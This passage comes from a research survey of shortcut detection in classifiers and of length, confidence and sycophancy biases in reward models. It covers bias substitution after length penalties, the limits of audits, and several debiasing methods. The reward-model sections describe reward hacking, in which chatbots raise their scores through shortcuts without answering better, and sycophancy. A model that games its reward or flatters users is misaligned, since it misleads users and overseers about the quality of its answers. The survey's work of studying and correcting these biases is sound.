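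Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where they expected it to confirm no shortcuts because opinion words are part of the task. It tested 13 word patterns from two datasets and confirmed none. This is a useful check for false alarms, although it used only one model and one random seed.

In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, six had changed the correct answer. If each of those six moved the classifier's probability from 1 to 0, they would lower the average by 0.06, twice the threshold in step 5. Faulty rewrites alone could therefore push a borderline pattern over the threshold.

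Redundancy can affect this test too, because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when the log-odds change. If eight shortcuts each add 1 to the log-odds, reversing one lowers the total from 8 to 6, but the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Ravuru and Srivastava usually remove all the confirmed patterns in an example together, which reduces this problem, but the measured effect is then an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes.

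They also applied the pipeline to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Human annotators had marked which of eight identity groups each comment mentioned, but the pipeline did not see those annotations. It found patterns for six of the groups and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most strongly associated with a label found only insults.

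The method can only find patterns that can be written as code, so it cannot detect many shortcuts based on topic or style. Its success on MultiNLI may overstate its ability to discover new shortcuts, because the language model was probably trained on papers about word overlap and negation.

### Comparing where models look

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. They need no edits to a suspected shortcut, but a highlighted region can contain both a shortcut and the object, as it did with the watermark on ImageNet's cartons. Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, tries to reduce this ambiguity by comparing three models:

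1. Take the model under test. Train a reference model for the same task on balanced data, and a third model to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender.
2. Make an attribution map for every test image with each model.
3. Divide the maps into regions, rank the regions by average importance, and take each region's median rank across all images.
4. Use the reference model's ranks to predict the ranks from the other two models, and keep the prediction errors, e_test and e_attribute.
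5. Calculate the partial correlation, corr(e_test, e_attribute).

A high correlation means that the model under test and the attribute model emphasise the same regions, beyond what the task explains. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for the biased CelebA models, between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays with sex as the attribute, and 0.89 for brain scans. As Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero on X-rays and became negative on CelebA.

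This pattern supports the measure, but the evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Two models can emphasise the same region for different reasons. The reference model may also use the shortcut, since balancing only makes it less useful. The p-values, which come from shuffling regions, may be too small because neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance. OSCAR also needs attribute labels to train two of its models, so it can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects.

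Bolaños and colleagues' audio pipeline produces candidate shortcuts. It masks 100-millisecond segments of a recording to see which ones affect the classifier, then silences all but the most important 10% or so. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

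The pipeline clearly named laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. The fourth, wind, appeared only as "Continuous Sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening to the clips. For the dog classifier, which had not learned its planted shortcut, the pipeline correctly produced no concept related to clocks.

It also produced some odd concepts. For the applause classifier trained on clean data, it listed "Explosion", probably a misidentified burst of applause, and "Beep", which may have been music cut off by the silencing. "Crowd Noise" was more informative, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels, but the classifier's reliance on it was not checked with an edit test. With only five planted pairs, the success rate is very uncertain.

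### Sparse autoencoders

Another possible source of candidate shortcuts is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers interpret these features and can strengthen or weaken one to see how the model's behaviour changes. In principle, this could reveal a shortcut that nobody had named.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed results. In one success, strengthening features related to regular expressions improved a language model's performance on code that needed regular expressions. But the features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data, and changing the same feature can have different effects on similar inputs. In one case, a feature associated with refusing requests appeared in chat data but did not generalise to ordinary web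 text.

Lee and colleagues also describe a problem that applies to hidden shortcuts in particular. If all the doctors in a dataset are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to them could represent either the profession or the gender. Determining which requires examples of female doctors or of men who are not doctors, so looking inside the model does not remove the need for outside information. None of these results comes from a direct test of whether sparse autoencoders can find an unnamed shortcut in a classifier, so they are reasons for caution, not proof that the approach fails.

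### Holding out a known shortcut

Researchers can test how a debiasing method treats hidden shortcuts by pretending not to know about one:

1. Choose a shortcut that they can measure, and withhold its labels and edits from the method, including when choosing settings.
2. Debias the model against the other known shortcuts.
3. Measure reliance on the withheld shortcut before and after debiasing.
4. Repeat with a different shortcut withheld.

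Li and colleagues used this design on UrbanCars, providing labels for one shortcut at a time and measuring reliance on the other. Alavi's test also used it, covering four of eight shortcuts and measuring the effect of the other four.

Discovery methods can be tested in the same way by withholding the shortcut's name instead, as in UNMASK's search for identity groups in CivilComments. To test MD-PEEL this way, Alavi listed keywords for the known shortcuts in five datasets before the search. In the run that covered all five, MD-PEEL's confirmed hypotheses matched the keywords on two datasets under a strict rule and on four when plurals counted. Most of the difference came from wording such as "watermarks" instead of "watermark".

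A debiasing method that does well on withheld shortcuts may still do poorly on unknown ones. Researchers probably noticed the known shortcuts because they were strong or easy to describe, and the remaining ones may be subtler. Results on a withheld shortcut can also depend on how it relates to the covered ones, since removing one shortcut may also remove another that fails on the same examples.

### An audited certificate

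Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error after edits that keep the correct label. If the model is wrong about an edited input, either it was already wrong about the original or the edit changed its answer. Its error on the edited data is therefore at most its original error plus the flip rate.

The measured flip rate may be too low if some accepted edits are bad, meaning that they changed the correct label. If a fraction δ of accepted edits are bad, the valid edits make up 1 − δ of the total, so their flip rate is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − δ. With allowances for sampling error, the certificate is:

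error on edited data ≤ e + a + max over edit types t of [(cₜ + bₜ) / (1 − dₜ)]

- e is the model's error on n ordinary test examples.
- cₜ is the flip rate on nₜ accepted edits of type t.
- dₜ is an upper confidence limit on the share of bad edits of type t, which comes from auditing a sample of them.
- a = √(ln(3/α) / 2n) and bₜ = √(ln(3τ/α) / 2nₜ), where τ is the number of edit types and 1 − α is the confidence level.

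Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on 1,000 test examples. There are two types of edit, with 1,000 accepted edits of each, and the higher flip rate is 1.5%. An audit of 50 edits of each type finds no bad ones. At 95% confidence, a is 4.5%, b is 4.9% and d is 9.1%, so the certificate limits the error rate to about 13.6%. Most of that comes from the sampling allowances, since the original error rate and the flip rate total only 3.5%.

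In Alavi's tests on bird photographs, the measured error stayed within the certificate's limit in all 20 cases, but the limit was similarly loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. On the cat and dog pictures, the average limit was 40% and the measured value was 27%.

The certificate covers only the listed types of edit, so it doesn't measure reliance on a shortcut that none of them changes. It also covers only single edits, not combinations. In the earlier example with strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, each edit has a flip rate of zero, so the certificate could be close to its minimum even though the model is wrong whenever both shortcuts point to the wrong answer.

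It also assumes that valid accepted edits are a fair sample of the original data. If a validator accepted edits only for inputs the model already got wrong, the error on edited data would be 100%, but the certificate would not reflect this. The test and audit data must be separate from the data used for training and discovery. The audit must also label every edit correctly, which Alavi's automatic audits of ordinary photographs could not guarantee.

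### What each measure can reveal

| Measure | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss or misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcut | Control over the training and test data | How far a model follows a known cue | Natural shortcuts that nobody planted |
| Group gap | Shortcut labels for test examples | Which groups lose accuracy | Flips that cancel out, and groups that differ in difficulty |
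| Flip test | An edit that changes only the shortcut | How often one feature decides the answer | Redundant shortcuts |
| Score test | The same edit and a suitable placebo | Dependence that does not change the answer | Whether that dependence causes errors |
| Probe | Labels for the suspected property | Information in the model's activations | Whether the model uses that information |
| UNMASK | Text patterns that code can express, and reliable rewrites | Unlisted patterns that affect predictions | Shortcuts based on topic or style, and each pattern's separate effect |
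| OSCAR | Attribute labels and aligned images | Regions that the task and attribute models both emphasise | Whether the shared regions reflect the same cue |
| Audio concept pipeline | Accurate descriptions of short sounds | Unlisted sounds near the segments that matter | Sounds that the captioning models mishear or describe vaguely |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that keep their meaning across datasets | Possible internal features to investigate | The right interpretation when two concepts always occur together |
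| Held-out shortcut | At least two measurable shortcuts | How a method treats a shortcut it does not cover | Shortcuts unlike the withheld one |
| Audited certificate | Fresh data, a fair sample of valid edits and an accurate audit | An upper limit on error after single edits | Unlisted shortcuts and combinations of edits |

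## What happens when reward models and chatbots are trained against one bias?

Training a chatbot to give shorter answers can also make it more confident and less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they added a length penalty to the reward used to train a small chatbot. They call this bias substitution, meaning that correcting a reward for one bias moves the trained model towards another. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty had side effects, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to use confidence as another way to earn reward or just had less room for caveats and detail.

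### Why reward models favour length, agreement and confidence

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person, or sometimes another model, has marked the better one. The usual training loss assumes that

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Training a reward model raises the score it gives the preferred response relative to the other. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the chatbot can raise its score by using the shortcut instead of answering better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

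Length is the best-known shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures showing that the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. Part of the correlation is legitimate, because a more informative answer usually needs more words. Reward models can also learn sycophancy, favouring responses that agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct.

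Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several of these biases. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a maths problem with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a verbose one (477 words). An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often at either length. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

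The same researchers tested for a bias towards confident answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong answers. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Subtracting a single bias

The simplest correction for length is a fixed penalty:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

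A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other methods estimate how much the reward depends on length, then subtract that amount.

Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the reward model. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ mainly in the bias, such as a verbose and a concise version of the same correct answer.
2. Average the model's final activations for each version. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p.
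3. For a new response with activations h, remove the part that lies along p:

   h′ = h − (p·h) p

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, w·h, the corrected reward is

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

The last term is the amount of the feature in the response multiplied by the feature's weight in the reward. The method therefore also subtracts one feature from the reward, but it estimates the size of the correction from the model.

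The corrections reduced the length and uncertainty biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. After the correction for uncertainty, the models still favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the original answers correctly, but favoured hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. The correction had therefore kept some useful information about when confidence was justified.

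Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models were harder to remove. Fein and colleagues suggest that such biases are entangled with quality and with one another, so removing a single direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

### The length-penalty experiment

To see what a correction does to a chatbot, Lamparth and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter chatbot Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a training method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each run lasted 600 training steps, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds per setting. With λ at 8, 100 extra tokens lowered a response's reward by 8 points.

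| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | unchanged | unchanged |
| Sycophancy | no significant change | no significant change |

The third row gives the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA has factual questions that the chatbot answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice.

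Training without the penalty left the chatbot's stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been, so the changes came from the penalty and not from RLHF in general. The chatbot was already overconfident without the penalty, with an average stated confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.56. With the penalty, stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because accuracy fell.

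### Did confidence replace length?

Lamparth and colleagues say the penalty redirected optimisation pressure from length to confidence. On this reading, the chatbot could no longer earn reward with long answers, so it earned more with confident ones. This would resemble the BERT and UrbanCars experiments, in which models debiased against one planted shortcut followed the other more often.

A simpler explanation is that caveats and supporting detail make a response longer, so a length penalty discourages them directly, even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues themselves note that penalising length discourages hedging, so the two explanations partly overlap.

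The accuracy results fit the simpler explanation fairly well. The chatbot did as well as before on MMLU, where it only has to choose an option, so it probably hadn't lost much knowledge. It did worse on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer, and a shorter response may leave out reasoning that would have led to the right one. But average length fell by only 17%. That seems a small cut to cause a 15-point drop in accuracy, unless its TriviaQA answers shrank by more than the average.

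The rise in confidence is harder to explain by dropped words alone. If the chatbot states its confidence as a number, a high number takes about as many tokens as a low one, so the penalty affects both about equally. Training on answers without caveats might still have taught the chatbot to sound certain in general.

Sycophancy is also related to length, so it provides another check. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. The length penalty in the training experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy, although this correlation suggests it might have increased it. The analysis and the experiment measured sycophancy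 differently, so this is only weak evidence against a general shift to correlated biases.

Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would repeat the training with the same penalty but a reward that is insensitive to confidence. If confidence rose just as much, the reward model's preferences would not be needed to explain the increase. The second would compare responses of equal length from the penalised and unpenalised chatbots. Any remaining difference in confidence could not be a direct result of length.

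It is also uncertain whether the penalty removed a bias. Its size was fixed in advance, not based on an estimate of how much this reward model favoured length. In tests by Fein and colleagues, several newer reward models already penalised long answers. If this one did too, the penalty strengthened an existing bias against length. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model, so other combinations might give different results.

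### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a chatbot trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality and in the average level of every other bias.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | At least one other bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
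| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty experiment counts as harmful substitution because confidence changed and factual accuracy fell. The definition does not depend on why confidence changed, so it applies whichever explanation is right.

The definition also ignores the direction of the change. A length correction that improved quality and happened to reduce sycophancy would be a "contaminated" success, although most people would prefer it to one that left sycophancy unchanged. Researchers who report bias substitution should therefore state whether the other bias became stronger or weaker.

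A correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve quality. It can also overcorrect by removing something useful, such as length that reflects a more complete answer. Testing several strengths helps tell these apart, because a correction that hurts quality at every strength is probably removing useful information.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to design the correction. For example, the same method might work when its designers estimate length bias from human judgments but fail when they estimate it from an AI judge's.

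### What an audit cannot show

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses, but the chatbot produces different responses, especially after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit distribution alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the audit includes the true quality of every response.

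A small example based on their proof shows why. Suppose a response has three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. Before training, the features of the chatbot's responses are normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality.

RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original chatbot. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and this penalty, the average of each feature moves by

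change in average = covariance of the feature with the reward / β

When β is 1, removing length from the reward lowers average length by 1 compared with training on the original reward. It also changes average confidence and average quality, each by minus its correlation with length. The table shows four chatbots that differ only in these correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
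|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit set, reward model and correction, so every audit score is the same. The cases differ only in their chatbots, which the audit does not examine.

The example also supports the simpler explanation of the length-penalty experiment. When length is removed, confidence would rise by 0.3 in the second and third cases whatever weight the reward gave it, even zero, because this chatbot's shorter responses were already more confident. In this model, the apparent shift of pressure to another bias is a side effect of the correlation between length and confidence.

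The theorem shows that an audit can fail to distinguish the outcomes, but not how often this happens in practice. The theorem also requires audit responses from a source other than the chatbot. If the audit used the chatbot's responses from before training, the four cases would have different correlations in the audit data, which a researcher could use to partly predict the outcome.

Audits that only check how a reward model ranks responses also miss changes in the scale of its rewards. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β. A correction that changes the scale can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour without affecting ranking accuracy.

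A second theorem shows that researchers can identify the correct outcome if they measure true quality and every listed bias in the responses of both trained chatbots. This follows almost directly, since those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, researchers have no perfect measure of quality and must use a substitute such as factual accuracy. They also learn nothing about biases missing from the list.

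### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues next tested two published corrections with best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This shows which responses the reward model favors without having to train a chatbot.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to the relation between reward and response length, then subtracts that curve from the reward. Across all responses in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which the usual audit would count as almost eliminating the bias.

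However, best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. After the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses within prompts, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer responses, and the bias was stronger than before in the four newer ones. Some questions call for longer answers than others, so a correction based on the correlation across prompts may be wrong for choosing between two answers to the same question.

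The effects on quality were mixed. On AlpacaEval, using the corrected reward to pick responses lowered the length-adjusted score for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. The researchers did not measure other biases in this test, so they could not tell whether the failures were due to substitution or overcorrection.

The second correction, the method from Fein and colleagues, improved quality for four of the five reward models, though quality fell in at least one setting. Several people, including the lead authors, worked on both papers, so they were reporting a weakness in their own method. No independent group has yet confirmed the larger claims about substitution.

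Other results also suggest that a reward model's audit score is a poor predictor of how good a chatbot it will train. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a widely used audit, produced the weakest chatbot.

### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or reducing quality.

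- In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the best-of-N tests above.
- Twelve tested a trained chatbot or selected responses and found an improvement, but did not report changes in a stated list of other biases.
- The remaining 13 did not measure quality in the responses produced after the correction.

The survey does not show that 30 corrections failed. The 12 works in the second group could be clean successes, contaminated successes or, because measures of quality are imperfect, harmful substitutions. The most noticeable gap is that none of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained chatbot's responses, even though many of the methods target length, which is related to hedging.

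The paper recommends four checks for anyone proposing a correction:

1. Use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting responses.
2. Measure other biases in those responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the rewards before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two chatbots from different model families, since the same correction can have different effects on each. Also check that the result does not depend on adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, which has no effect on what the chatbot should learn.

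These checks are practical for researchers who can already run a reward model, because best-of-N selection needs no training. A good result would support a claim of "no substitution" only for the biases measured.

### When training against one bias reduces others

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo against one bias and found that others weakened too, so substitution is not inevitable. They asked the model a question, recorded its reasoning and answer, then added a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that a particular answer is right. They trained the model to respond as it had without the cue, rather than subtracting anything from a reward.

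Training a model against one bias can also reduce biases it was not trained against. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained against one type of cue, biased reasoning from that cue fell by 86% on tasks not used in training. Biased reasoning from other types of cue fell by an average of 37%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and the average may include individual biases that did not improve.

The form of the training may explain the difference. A length penalty only discourages long responses, and the chatbot can avoid it in many ways. Consistency training gives the model a complete response to imitate, so becoming more confident or more sycophantic would usually move it away from that response. Many of the biases in the test also involved a misleading cue in the prompt, so a model could resist several of them by learning to ignore such cues. No similar change would correct both length and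 overconfidence in a chatbot's answers.

Consistency training takes its target response from the model itself, so if the model is already biased without the added cue, training can reinforce that bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later paper, *Consistency training can entrench misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), as a case of unwanted behaviour outside the training target and count it as an unnamed example of substitution. But entrenching an existing problem is different from replacing one bias with another, and the two need different tests. To detect entrenchment, researchers need to know how the model behaved before training, including without the cue.

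### Do newer methods cover biases they were not told about?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to correct more than one bias, or biases that nobody has specified. They differ in how much information the designer has to provide, and few tests show what happens to a bias the designer left out.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, require the most information. Their method, DIR, needs a label b for each bias in every training pair, such as which response is longer. It trains the reward model to maximise

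I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; b)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Unlike a correlation, it can capture nonlinear relationships, so DIR may remove forms of length bias that a simple penalty would miss. The paper reports improvements for length, sycophancy and formatting, and on general tests of the trained chatbots, but DIR targeted each of these biases. Training against length alone and then measuring sycophancy and formatting would be one way to test whether a model replaces a targeted bias with others.

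*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can choose which bias to correct from a list of attributes it is given, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It learns a correction to the reward model's last layer for each attribute. For a new set of responses, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the reward, then applies one or more of the corrections. It does not need to know which of the new responses people preferred.

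Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on a benchmark where style favours the wrong answer. On a similar benchmark built from human votes, the combination raised accuracy by 18.0 points, compared with 15.7 for a single correction. An AI judge found that chatbots trained with one corrected reward model were less sycophantic and less needlessly verbose, while the quality of their responses stayed about the same.

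This is better evidence than an audit alone because it comes from the trained chatbots' responses. However, verbosity and sycophancy both correspond to attributes on the original list, and the judge did not rate confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment. With BiasReducer, no one has to specify which listed bias matters for a dataset, but it still does not correct biases missing from the list.

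The method in *Patterning in Practice* uses a benchmark instead of the list. RM-Bench contains right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its Easy part, the right response is more elaborate, and in its Hard part, the wrong one is. A reward model that favours elaborate responses does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Wang and colleagues aim to reduce this gap by changing the weight of each training pair. They sample many slightly different versions of a trained reward model and calculate, for each pair,

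susceptibility = −Cov(loss on part of the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If model versions that do better on a pair also tend to do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. The method combines these estimates to find weights that should make the model better on Hard and worse on Easy, then retrains it. The table shows accuracy for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, averaged over five runs. One version of the method used three targets, the scores on Easy, Normal and Hard. The other used 15, with a separate target for each subject area.

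| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard and fell 14.0 points on Easy. It also fell slightly on Normal, where both responses have the same style. The model therefore relied less on style but did not become better at judging content.

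The three-target version became much worse at scoring responses to prompts that mention sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, an effect nobody had targeted. Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation that left those pairs out of the intervention. They then used the finding to design the 15 targets. The new version did better overall on RM-Bench, which had supplied the targets, but its loss on RewardBench 2, which had not, grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

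The last two methods try to separate useful information from shortcuts without being told what the shortcuts are. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible under certain conditions if several people have labelled the data. If one person's preferences depend on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, the method keeps features 3 and 4, which both people use, and treats the rest as personal biases.

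The guarantee holds only if every labeller uses all the legitimate features and no single shortcut influences them all. Length could easily break the second condition, because a bias that all labellers share would look like a genuine preference. Ng and colleagues tested only the easier case, in which the designer supplies information about the bias, so their result for unknown biases is still theoretical.

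*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a practical test. Its method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's internal representation of each response into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. A separate network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes this prediction possible. Another loss ensures that the original representation can still be reconstructed from the two parts together.

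Yang and colleagues trained CausalRM without specifying length or sycophancy as biases, then measured both and report that the reward became less sensitive to them. They also report better chatbots after RLHF, for both maths and general conversation. Of the five methods, this is the clearest case of researchers checking biases that they had not given to the training procedure. But they had both biases in mind when they designed the method, so the test is closer to withholding a known shortcut than to discovering an unknown one.

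It is unclear why the split should put shortcuts in the second part. If length predicts people's preferences in the training data, it helps the first part predict the reward, and the second network pushes it out of the second part, so both pressures favour keeping length in the reward. Limiting how much information the first part can hold may remove weak or redundant shortcuts, but it gives no general way to distinguish a strong shortcut from a useful feature. The training data alone do not contain that distinction, as Lin and colleagues proved for classifiers.
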